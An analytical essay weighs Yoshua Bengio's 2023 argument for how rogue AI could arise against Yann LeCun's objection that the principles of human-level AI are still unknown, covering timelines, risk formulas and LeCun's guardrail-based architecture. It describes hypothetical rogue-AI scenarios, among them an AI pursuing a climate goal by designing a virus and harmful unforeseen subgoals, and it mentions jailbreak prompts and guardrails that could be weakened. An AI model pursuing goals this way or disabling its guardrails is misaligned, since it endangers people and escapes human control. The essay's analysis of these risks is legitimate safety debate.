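# Yann LeCun's objection to Yoshua Bengio's "How Rogue AIs May Arise" that the principles of human-level AI are not yet known

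## What Bengio argued in May 2023

In May 2023 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued step by step in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that people could one day build an artificial intelligence (AI) capable of causing a catastrophe on its own. Around the same time, his longtime colleague Yann LeCun held that the worry was premature because nobody yet knew the principles on which such a system would run. "Principles" here means what an engineer would need to know about how learning, reasoning and planning work before starting to build. Bengio's argument contains a condition about those principles, and much of the dispute is about how to read it.

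Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton. According to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, they won for work that made deep neural networks (layered programs that learn from examples) a critical part of computing. In 2023 Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, while LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun told US senators that he and Bengio had set up a research programme on learning in machines and brains in 2014.

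The post followed a hectic half-year in AI. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and can answer questions or write essays. Mannie (2023) reported for Global News that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, with Bengio listed first among the prominent signatories. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but "an unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google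 and voices fears about the field* (2023), Hinton left Google at the start of May and began to speak about the technology's dangers.

Bengio published the post on 22 May. Soon afterwards he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio (2023) recalled in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that LeCun publicly disagreed with both the letter and the statement.

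### The definitions and hypotheses

Bengio sets out his argument almost like a proof, with two definitions, two hypotheses and three claims. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". An AI can therefore be potentially rogue without ever hurting anyone. Bengio adds that no AI system was dangerous enough to escape human control when he was writing.

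Bengio's Hypothesis 1 is that "Human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines." He believes biologists generally agree that the brain is a complex machine. If people could work out the principles that make it intelligent, he argues, they should be able to build human-level AI, which matches people across the range of intellectual abilities, or something more intelligent. He thinks anyone who disagrees must either believe in some supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of causal relationships and computations that do not depend on the material that carries them out.

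This is a strong argument only that human-level AI is possible. Birds have always shown that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but for nearly all of human history nobody could build an aeroplane.

Hypothesis 2 is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence because of the technical advantages of computers. An AI could copy itself onto every machine it had access to, and all the copies could pool what they learned. Engineers already train large neural networks across many processors in this way. An AI system also has the memory and bandwidth to read the whole internet fairly quickly, whereas a person takes in information through narrow channels. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that a human would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read what ChatGPT absorbed in a few months.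 In the post he also compares power use, which is about 12 watts for a brain and on the order of a million watts for a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors.

These advantages amplify a learning ability that a system must already have. The LLMs of 2023 already had the advantages in copying, memory and electricity, but they were still not human-level AI. Bengio acknowledges in the post that part of what was needed was missing. Evolution equipped brains with what he calls inductive biases, built-in tricks of structure and learning that state-of-the-art systems did not yet exploit, and he points to research, some of it his own, that tries to find them.

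### The three claims

Bengio also defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, possibly as subgoals of goals that people gave it, and acts to achieve them. A system can be autonomous in this sense even if its designer didn't want it to be, because working out how to reach a goal already involves forming subgoals. Bengio expects understanding and controlling the environment to be a recurring subgoal, because it helps with almost any other aim.

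Claim 1 is that, under both hypotheses, people could build an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligent AI, where "superintelligent" means smarter than humans across the board. Bengio argues that researchers already know how to train goal-directed systems, at some level of performance, by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Combining this method with superintelligence would produce the AI he describes. He says in a parenthesis that the superintelligence would come from "some improvements" over the pre-training that developers already use for LLMs. This is the closest he comes to estimating how much is missing, and he offers no argument for it.

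Bengio's Claim 2 is that such a system would be potentially rogue if its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. His example is an AI instructed to fix climate change. It designs a virus that decimates the human population, because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm and humans are the main obstacle to the fix. Bengio grants that researchers may learn to align such systems, meaning to make their behaviour match what people intend. But he writes that they have not done so yet, and that a gap in power between the AI and humans could amplify even a slight misalignment.

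In Claim 3, Bengio argues that under the two hypotheses, someone could build a potentially rogue AI "as soon as the required principles for building superintelligence will be known". The only other requirement is a failure of alignment, which two decades of research suggest to Bengio could easily happen. He adds that this shows only that people could build a rogue AI, and the rest of the post discusses why they might.

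Bengio thinks a rogue AI would arise fastest if someone with the skills and means built one to destroy humanity or part of it. Such people are rare, and at present few individuals can do harm on that scale. A public recipe, cheap hardware and open-source models would let more people do it. Bengio points out that users had needed only a few months to find prompts that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions.

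Builders who mean no harm could also produce a rogue AI, through subgoals that nobody foresaw. An army might give an AI the task of wrecking an enemy's computer networks, and the AI might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Bengio compares this with a company that aims to make a profit within the law and finds loopholes. Competition makes the problem worse, because firms and states racing each other have reason to prefer more powerful and more autonomous systems, and they will copy whichever designs win.

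### The condition in Claim 3

Claim 3 is conditional: if people know the principles for building superintelligence, then someone could build a potentially rogue AI. It gives no date or probability for the discovery of those principles. Someone who believes that the principles are a century away can accept Claim 3 in full, and so can LeCun, who denied that anyone had them in 2023.

Bengio's conditional still makes a substantive claim, because the words "as soon as" rule out a safe interval between knowing how to build superintelligence and being able to build a dangerous one. A critic could answer that whoever discovers the principles will also discover how to control the AI. Bengio already replies to this in the post's summary, where he says that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is not clear how they would stop somebody from building unsafe AI. I think this reply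 is sound as far as it goes, since a builder can always leave out a safety measure.

Bengio makes one direct statement about timing in the post, writing that the future in which people know how to build superintelligent AI is "closer than most people expected just a year ago". He places that knowledge in the future, so he did not think people had it in May 2023. He also doesn't say how much closer it is. In his Senate testimony he recalled that he had previously expected human-level AI in somewhere between a few decades and a century, and "closer" than that could still be a long way off. A month after the post, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years.

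Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Bengio told the senators that researchers had mostly figured out the principles of System 1 but still lacked some of those behind System 2. He said that LeCun agreed with him on this, while Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known.

In two places, however, the post's wording does not keep to the condition. One is the explanation of Hypothesis 2, which supposes that Hypothesis 1 is correct and glosses it as meaning that "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities". But Hypothesis 1 is about what is possible, and people can be sure that something is possible without understanding how to make it. The difference affects Claim 1, which rests on both hypotheses. If Hypothesis 1 concerns possibility, "could be built" means that nothing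 in nature forbids it, whereas if Hypothesis 1 concerns understanding, the phrase means that engineers could start work.

The possibility reading must be the intended one, because the condition "as soon as" the principles are known would be redundant in Claim 3 if the hypotheses already included knowing them. Bengio put this more clearly in his testimony two months later, saying that "once we can develop" AI systems on principles like those of human intelligence, they will probably surpass people in most cognitive tasks.

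The other slip is at the start of the section on malicious builders, where Bengio asks how long it would take someone to build a rogue AI once people know the recipe. He adds that knowing it is "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3". Claim 3 does not imply this, because it covers what follows from discovering the recipe, not whether anyone will discover it. His conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that researchers who keep studying intelligence will eventually understand it. That premise is plausible, given Hypothesis 1 and the money going into the field, but it is compatible with a wait of five years or two hundred.

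An objection about missing principles has force at these two points, where the wording omits the condition and seems to assume that the principles are known or soon will be, which LeCun disputed. The objection does not affect the argument if the condition is applied throughout. Some early readers overlooked the condition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarised the post as a three-step argument that a rogue superintelligent agent is possible, and left out the clause about principles.

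The timing matters because Bengio wanted action in 2023. He wrote that the danger from malicious builders was enough on its own to justify massive investment in policy and research, and that a ban on giving autonomy and agency to systems beyond GPT-4 "would be a good start". In *AI Scientists*, a post from earlier the same month, he had proposed an alternative, an AI with no goals and no power to act. It would have a world model, an internal picture of how the world works from which it can predict the results of actions. A conditional with no date cannot show that such measures are urgent without some view of how likely the discovery is and how soon it might come.

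A month later he put that missing piece into the argument. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked experts to assign probabilities to four statements, all on the assumption that society and its regulations do not change in relevant ways. Statement A is that, ten years from now at the latest, people will know how to build a superhuman AI cheaply enough for a midsize company. ("Superhuman" is a lower bar than "superintelligent": the system has to outperform people on a vast array of tasks, but not on all of them.) Statement B is that, given A, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic. Statement C is that, given A, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. Statement D is that existing defences will protect us even so. The risk is then approximately

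P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. If A, B and C are each given 50% and D is given 80%, numbers chosen only for illustration, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. A reader who accepts the other numbers but thinks the principles are probably far off, and so gives A only 5%, gets 0.75%.

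## LeCun's case that the worry is premature

LeCun's objection bears mainly on statement A, because he thought researchers still lacked basic ideas needed to build human-level AI. He seems never to have answered Bengio's post by name. A month after it appeared, LeCun told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that Bengio was "more concerned about more immediate threats" than about an intelligent system taking over the world (Griffiths, 2023). That description poorly fits a post about rogue superintelligence, so LeCun probably did not have the post in mind.

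LeCun and Bengio argued directly on Facebook in October 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*, LeCun called on a "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up for the technology, and in the exchange that followed he urged people to design systems for safety instead of imagining catastrophes. "The principles are not yet known" is a summary of the objection he made in talks, interviews and posts during those months. He spoke of a missing "blueprint", missing "essential concepts" and an architecture that nobody had invented.

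### From airliners to house cats

LeCun held this view before ChatGPT was released. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which he called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and put any risk of one decades away. He wrote that it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

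In spring 2023 LeCun wrote on Twitter that many discussions of AI safety were as speculative as discussions of airliner safety in 1890. He thought arguments about risks and safety mechanisms were premature until somebody had a basic design and demonstrations of a system that could credibly reach human-level intelligence.

That April he discussed the pause letter with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will equal or surpass people in every domain in the next few decades. But he asks how anyone could design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist, or safe jet engines before aeroplanes were invented.

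By June, LeCun was comparing questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He made the comparison at a press event in Paris, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, and again to Griffiths just before the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI is an existential threat. He said his main point was that safety is "just another engineering problem", and that people struggle to imagine the solution because nobody has invented the architecture yet.

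In October LeCun told the Financial Times that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until researchers had a design that could rival a cat at learning. He made a similar argument in a May 2024 post, which Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces. He wrote that controlling AI far more intelligent than people was not an urgent problem until researchers had at least "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine that could outdo a house cat. He expected it to take years to match cats and more years to match people.

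LeCun surely meant the aviation comparisons to be about the order of the work, in which invention comes first and safety engineering follows. Taken literally as forecasts, they would give very different waits. In 1925, another year that LeCun used, the first jet airline service was 27 years away. But Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew nine years later, in 1939. A nine-year wait from 2023 would put human-level AI in about 2032, well inside the range of 5 to 20 years that Bengio gave that summer.

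### What LeCun thought was missing

LeCun often started from how little practice people need. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, but in 2023 no robot could do the same. He told Ng that an LLM, by contrast, was trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person some 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He inferred that people and animals learn in a way that current methods do not capture. LeCun (2023) wrote "We are missing something big!" in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a July talk at MIT.

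LeCun thought the biggest missing piece was a world model that a machine could learn mostly by watching. A system would also need to reason, and to plan by breaking a long task into shorter ones. In later statements he added lasting memory. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* reports that in October 2024 he said LLMs lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and a grasp of the physical world, all of which a cat has. He chose a cat for the comparison because it has abilities such as judging a jump, despite having almost none of an LLM's knowledge.

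LeCun gave several reasons why bigger LLMs would not fill the gap. Much of common sense is not written down anywhere, so a system that learns only from text never encounters it. LLMs are also autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and feed each one back in to predict the next. They spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is. And on the MIT slides, LeCun argued that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

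P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs were "doomed" without a major redesign and bet that they would disappear within five years.

The formula is weaker than it looks because it treats every token as equally likely to be wrong and every mistake as final. A model that notices a mistake and corrects it can still reach a correct answer. A model can also get around the limit on computation by writing out intermediate steps, which lets it use more computation on harder questions. LeCun's observations about driving and dishwashers were better evidence. They showed that something was missing in 2023, but not how hard it would be to find.

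### The architecture he proposed

LeCun had already sketched a remedy in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposed a system with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change under different actions. A cost module scores how bad each state is, and LeCun likens this score to discomfort. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other five modules for the task.

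When the system has to think before acting, it goes through seven steps:

1. The perception module turns signals from sensors into a representation of the present state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and the system repeats the simulation until it has a cheap plan.
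6. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, then starts again from what it now perceives.
7. The memory stores the states and costs, so that the system can learn from them.

Control engineers have used a version of this loop, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's system would differ by learning its world model and part of its cost function. It could also train a fast, reactive module to imitate the results of slow planning. LeCun compares the fast module to System 1 and the slow planning to System 2.

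The world model would leave out irrelevant details. A driver, for example, needs to predict whether the car in front will brake, but not how the leaves will move on the trees beside the road. LeCun's proposed design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts an abstract representation of what comes next. Stacking several such models would allow planning at several levels. In an example from the MIT slides, a person in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The upper level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane. The distance to the airport then becomes the quantity to reduce at the level below, by going down to the street and finding a taxi.

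Safety was supposed to come from the cost module. The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in and the system cannot change by learning. LeCun insists on this to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs and can direct the system towards subgoals. By 2023 LeCun was describing the built-in safety terms as guardrail objectives, which apply to every state in a plan, at every level. If a plan passes through a forbidden state, its cost goes up and the planner looks for another. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that such a system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke its guardrails.

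That guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, because the cost module scores predicted states. A harmful plan can pass if the world model predicts its results wrongly, and the MIT slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem. The guarantee also depends on someone writing a function that recognises harm. LeCun thought this was manageable because it resembles making laws for people, but Bengio's post had used companies that exploit legal loopholes to illustrate how AI could go wrong. In May 2023 Steven Byrnes argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the architecture could lead to controllable AI only if someone solved a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

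The configurator poses another difficulty. It sets the weights of the terms that are summed to give the intrinsic cost, so it could in effect switch a guardrail off by setting a weight near zero. LeCun saw part of this danger and warned in the paper that letting the configurator alter the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the guardrails hard to control. He also called the configurator the "most mysterious" module and left open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals, yet unforeseen subgoals are the main way Bengio thinks a rogue AI could arise without anyone intending it. LeCun's system would be goal-directed AI in Bengio's sense, and its safety would depend on the configurator, which LeCun had specified less fully than any other module.

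LeCun acknowledged that nobody had built the system. "So we don't know if it works," he told Griffiths. He ended his answer by saying, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

### The premises of the objection

Put together, LeCun's statements make an argument of roughly this form:

1. Nobody yet knows the principles of human-level AI.
2. Nobody can make a system safe before there is a design for it.
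3. Development will be gradual, and builders will stop if a system proves unsafe.
4. Therefore, worrying about rogue AI now is premature.

Premise 1 is compatible with Bengio's Claim 3, which applies only once people know the principles. The conclusion therefore has to depend on premises 2 and 3.

Premise 2 is plainly true of testing, since a system cannot be tested before it exists. But LeCun's objection depends on the stronger claim that little useful safety work is possible in advance, and his own paper is evidence against that. He specified an unchangeable cost module for a system that he expected to take many years to build, and Byrnes was able to look for flaws in that module without a working system. LeCun could fairly answer that analysing a particular design is different from worrying about superintelligence in general, but some of the dangers in Bengio's post, such as malicious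 builders and competition between states, depend very little on the design.

On premise 3, LeCun told Griffiths that human-level AI would not simply emerge one day. People would have to build it deliberately, beginning with systems much less intelligent than humans, which they could run in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and turn off. He told TIME that skipping these steps would be like putting a thousand people on an untested jet and sending it across the Atlantic. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's safe aviation had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun assumed that society could absorb AI accidents and learn from them, as it could with those crashes, and wrote on Twitter that getting safety slightly wrong might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. Bengio's Claim 2 directly challenges that assumption, because he thought a large gap in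 power could amplify a slight misalignment.

The other half of premise 3 is that builders will stop if a system is unsafe. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," LeCun said in Paris, according to Taylor. He cited two precedents to Griffiths, nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets. Orion is an awkward example, because its builders did not have to restrain themselves. It ended largely because of a 1963 treaty in which governments banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

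LeCun accepted that people with bad intentions would have a reason to build dangerous machines. He answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He may be right, but that AI would also have to be able to stop an attack in time. In Bengio's worst case, an attacker needs to succeed only once, so defenders would have to block every serious attempt.

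Premise 3 also does not depend on whether anyone knows the principles of human-level AI. If premise 3 is true, there would be little reason to worry even after someone discovers them, so the worry would be unnecessary rather than premature. If it is false, premise 1 shows only that the danger has not arrived yet.

### Three meanings of "premature"

"Premature" could mean that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon, that nobody can usefully study its dangers yet, or that it is too early to regulate. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

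LeCun and Bengio were closer on dates than their public quarrel suggests. In his MIT slides, LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "Years to decades", with cat-level and dog-level AI coming first. Bengio's 5 to 20 years fits within that range. LeCun's range is too wide to determine how probable statement A is.

LeCun's approach to safety research was milder than his slogans. When Ng said that putting more effort into AI safety and alignment would be more constructive than a pause, LeCun agreed. He told Griffiths that he had thought a lot about designing AI for safety. But he rejected trying to settle the matter by argument before there was anything to test, and on the slides he proposed solving alignment by trial and error in sandboxes.

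His case against regulation was firmer and depended less on the missing principles. He told Ng that governments should regulate products but not research and development, because restricting research would reduce the knowledge people could use to make the technology safer. If a small trial showed real harm, he would stop that product. He told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models was like regulating jet airlines in 1925, but also that some of the companies asking for rules wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. His objections to restricting research and to regulatory capture could hold even if human-level AI were a year away. They count against the pause and against Bengio's suggested ban on giving autonomy to systems beyond GPT-4, but not against the funding Bengio wanted for safety research. LeCun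 was already doing some of that research.

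## Bengio's reply that nobody knows the timeline

Bengio agreed with LeCun that current AI systems lacked some ingredients. On 22 June 2023, a month after the post on rogue AI, Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in the Munk Debate that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against them. Before the debate, Bengio told Griffiths that he called the missing ingredients System 2. Researchers might find them in a few years or it might take decades, he said, "but can we take a chance?"

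Bengio therefore accepted LeCun's premise but rejected his conclusion. Over the next year he gave several reasons, some of which hold even if human-level AI is a long way off.

### The estimate of 5 to 20 years

Bengio wrote his FAQ as a dialogue with a sceptic, who at several points sounds like LeCun. The sceptic first says that AI lacks fundamental pieces and may need decades or centuries to acquire them. Bengio agrees that pieces are missing, but answers that huge sums are being spent on finding them and that AI has improved unexpectedly fast. He gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, or 2028 to 2043 counting from 2023. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, his range was 20 to 100 years.

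ChatGPT greatly changed Bengio's estimate, even though he didn't see it as a scientific breakthrough. He told Griffiths that the recent advances "were not even scientific advances", because they came from more computing power and more data. If the missing ingredients are ideas, the success of scaling is little evidence of how soon somebody will have them. But it does suggest that fewer are needed, since scaling alone had produced a command of language that Bengio had thought was decades away. He concluded that "minor algorithmic changes" might close the rest of the gap within a few years. That is a good reason to take an early date seriously, but not to think it likely.

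The sceptic in the FAQ also says that researchers often climb one mountain only to find another behind it. "Very true," Bengio answers, adding that there may or may not be a major obstacle that nobody can see yet. Self-driving cars ran into this kind of obstacle. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng admits he was too optimistic about them, and LeCun says that nobody has reached level 5 autonomy, which means driving anywhere without human help. Companies had spent billions on that problem too, so heavy investment doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Experts expected self-driving cars too early and fluent chatbots too late, which suggests that their forecasts can be wrong in either direction.

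This record supports Bengio's claim that nobody knows the timeline, but it also suggests that his interval was too narrow. If the two tails of the interval are equal, he gave only a 2.5% chance that superhuman AI would take more than 20 years. Yet later in the same FAQ he writes that it "could still be decades in the future". He had also just replaced a range of 20 to 100 years with one that overlaps it only at 20 years, and such a large revision was a good reason to choose a wider range. His reply is stronger without the interval, because it only requires that an early date be a serious possibility.

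### How close they were on dates

Bengio told Griffiths that many experts, including LeCun, thought AI smarter than people "could come in just a few years". At least one observer of the debate understood LeCun to allow for human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, by a route other than LLMs. Karl von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), lists LeCun among those who thought superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future, although important elements were missing. Mitchell was the debater who thought superintelligence too distant to take seriously, and *Munk Debate on AI* also distinguishes her view from LeCun's.

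LeCun's own estimates were somewhat later. In April he told Ng that machines would match or surpass people "in the next few decades". Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that he told the BBC in June it would take years, if not decades. In December, in a post quoted by DailyAI, he said human-level AI was "clearly not in the next 5 years". Bengio was therefore wrong to say LeCun expected it might take just a few years. A range of 5 to 20 years fits LeCun's statements better, but it covers only the earlier part of "the next few decades".

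LeCun's December statement hardly conflicts with Bengio's interval, which starts at five years. Both men thought superhuman AI very unlikely before the middle of 2028. They differed more about how late it might arrive, since Bengio was almost certain it would come by 2043 and LeCun thought it could well take longer.

A difference of that size cannot explain why one of them saw an existential threat and the other did not. The audience sided with Bengio before and after the debate, but its support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, according to figures quoted in a comment on von Wendt's post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

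### The years that laws and treaties need

Bengio told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because governments had taken decades "to do not much against climate change". He returned to this argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024, as his most important answer to people who expect human-level AI only in many decades. He wrote that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that laws, regulators and treaties take many years to set up.

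This is the best argument in Bengio's reply because it holds even if LeCun is right about the timeline. Suppose countries need ten years to negotiate a treaty and start enforcing it. If superintelligence is 30 years away, they can safely wait 20 years before negotiating, but only if they know it is that far away. Otherwise they need a warning sign at least ten years before it arrives.

LeCun in effect proposed such a sign when he asked for a design that could rival a cat. Whether it is safe to wait for that design depends on how long it would then take to build a dangerous system. LeCun expected the work to take years, with many intermediate systems that people could test. Bengio worried most that someone might find a better algorithm and run it on existing computers and data, producing a sudden jump in intelligence. There would then be almost no warning, even if LeCun had been right until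 that day that nobody knew the principles.

Neither man could show how much warning there would be. LeCun told Griffiths that ChatGPT surprised researchers less than the public because their surprises had come two or three years earlier. That is some evidence for his view that experts see progress before everyone else does. But two or three years is a short time to negotiate a treaty, and the experts disagreed about what the early signs meant.

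### Precautions that need no finished design

The sceptic in the FAQ also makes LeCun's aviation argument, asking whether anyone could have worked out aeroplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio replies that he used to think the same way, but that with over 100 million ChatGPT users "we are well past the Wright brothers stage".

The number of users is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that people find LLMs useful, which LeCun never denied. He told TIME that LLMs were an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. If he is right, AI could have a billion users while the principles of human-level AI remained unknown. Bengio also offers a better answer, a working hypothesis that superhuman AI would be the current kind of neural network trained to reason, plan and imagine alternatives. Safety researchers could study such a system in outline before anyone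 built it, although some of their work would be wasted if LeCun turned out to be right about LLMs.

Other precautions depend even less on the design. Bengio lists licensing, audits, reporting requirements and tests for dangerous capabilities, which governments could apply to any powerful AI. As a precedent, he cites the regulation of biological agents under rules that do not depend on the exact pathogen. This is a good parallel, because a laboratory can install airlocks before it knows which germs it will handle. His other precedent, a set of proposals from the 1910s to control atomic power, shows only that people can think ahead, since governments passed the first atomic energy laws only after the bomb.

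Bengio admits that it is hard to regulate something that does not exist yet, and mentions the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is that a technology is easiest to steer early, when society knows least about its harms, and hard to change by the time society understands them. LeCun worries more about acting too early, and Bengio about acting too late.

According to *Munk Debate on AI*, Bengio observed during the debate that LeCun had been proposing solutions to the safety problem, which meant "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". LeCun could agree and still say that an engineering problem is no reason for alarm.

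### Danger from AI that is better at only some things

Bengio also argues in the FAQ that an AI could be catastrophic without matching people at everything. He calls a superhuman system "superdangerous" if it would seriously threaten humanity when given the wrong goals. He lists strategic reasoning, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technologies as skills that could make a system superdangerous. An AI that was good with language but very bad at controlling robots could still manipulate people or pay them to act for it.

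By July 2024, Bengio had a more specific threshold, an AI that matched the best human AI researchers. Once developers had trained one, they could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break. He thought this larger workforce might advance AI from human level to superintelligence within months.

This argument weakens LeCun's evidence. A system could write malicious code or improve a learning algorithm without being able to load a dishwasher, so some of what LeCun found missing may have little to do with the danger. But a long research project or a complicated attack requires reasoning and planning, and in 2023 both men thought that AI was still poor at these. A dangerous system may require fewer undiscovered principles than LeCun suggested, but Bengio has not shown that it requires none.

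He also remarks that a virus could destroy humanity even though it has virtually no intelligence. The comparison does not help us judge how dangerous an AI would be, because a virus does harm by multiplying inside people's bodies. An AI with a few outstanding skills would have to do its damage in some other way, and people defending against it might be able to exploit whatever it was bad at.

### How much precaution the uncertainty justifies

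The sceptic in the FAQ suggests ignoring extinction because it is so uncertain. Bengio agrees that uncertain risks should count for less, but says the size of the harm matters too. He also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible and only the details are unclear, he thinks it is sensible to investigate them.

LeCun worried that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. He told TIME that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off", and he thought that belief was a big jump. In a discussion with Ng, he compared the pause letter to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he said turned a leading centre of science into an intellectual backwater. Bengio has the sceptic raise the possibility that a government might put everyone under surveillance to prevent an AI catastrophe. He replies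 that protecting democracy is part of reducing the risk, because authoritarian governments lack the checks that stop leaders from acting on false beliefs.

In his October 2023 Facebook exchange with LeCun, Bengio argued for prudence, which does not require believing in any particular scenario. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, but they also consider the premium. A government cannot work out from an appeal to prudence how much to spend on precautions.

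Some of Bengio's proposals require much greater sacrifices than others. Safety research and tests of new models require only small ones, so even a small chance of catastrophe could justify them. A ban on giving autonomy to advanced systems would mean forgoing some useful products and perhaps useful knowledge. To defend it, Bengio would need to show that the ban was likely to reduce the risk and that a measure requiring less sacrifice would not work as well. His point that nobody knows the timeline is enough to justify the research, but it leaves the case for the ban incomplete.

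In July 2024, Bengio responded to the charge that he was repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. He said that the probabilities were not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He also said that the losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable. This answers the charge if the 5% is a meaningful estimate, but Bengio acknowledges that such figures are subjective and would not be enough on their own to determine policy.

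### What missing principles do to the risk

The formula in Bengio's FAQ shows how much LeCun's objection could change the overall risk. Its four terms, in short, are the chances of affordable superhuman AI within ten years (A), deliberate misuse (B), dangerous misalignment (C) and defences that hold (D). Purely as an illustration, let P(A) be 0.5, P(B) 0.2, P(C) 0.3 and P(D) 0.9. The risk is then

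0.5 × [1 − (0.8 × 0.7)] × 0.1 = 0.022, or 2.2%

If missing principles lower P(A) to 0.1, the risk falls to 0.44%, but few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

Bengio's interval of 5 to 20 years implies a value for P(A) close to the higher one. If he thought superhuman AI was equally likely to take half or twice as long as his central estimate, that estimate is 10 years. This gives even odds within ten years, or slightly less once the system also has to be affordable. A show of hands among researchers at a workshop gave some outside support for a figure of this size, though most of them knew little about AI safety. It produced an estimate of 10% to 50% that was attributed to Bengio, who explained in a comment on von Wendt's post that it was for superhuman AI, not existential risk.

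A lower P(A) alone cannot explain LeCun's far lower estimate of the overall risk. According to von Wendt, he compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Even with P(A) at 0.1, the risk in the example is that low only if the chance of defences failing is about 1 in 4.4 million. The comparison is rough because Bengio's formula also covers catastrophes short of extinction, but nearly all of LeCun's confidence must have come from his belief that people would build AI safely and keep it under control.

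Treating B and C as independent is a simplification, because careless oversight would probably make both more likely. It makes little difference in this example, since the chance of at least one of them is between 30% and 50% depending on how much they overlap, which puts the total risk between 1.5% and 2.5%.

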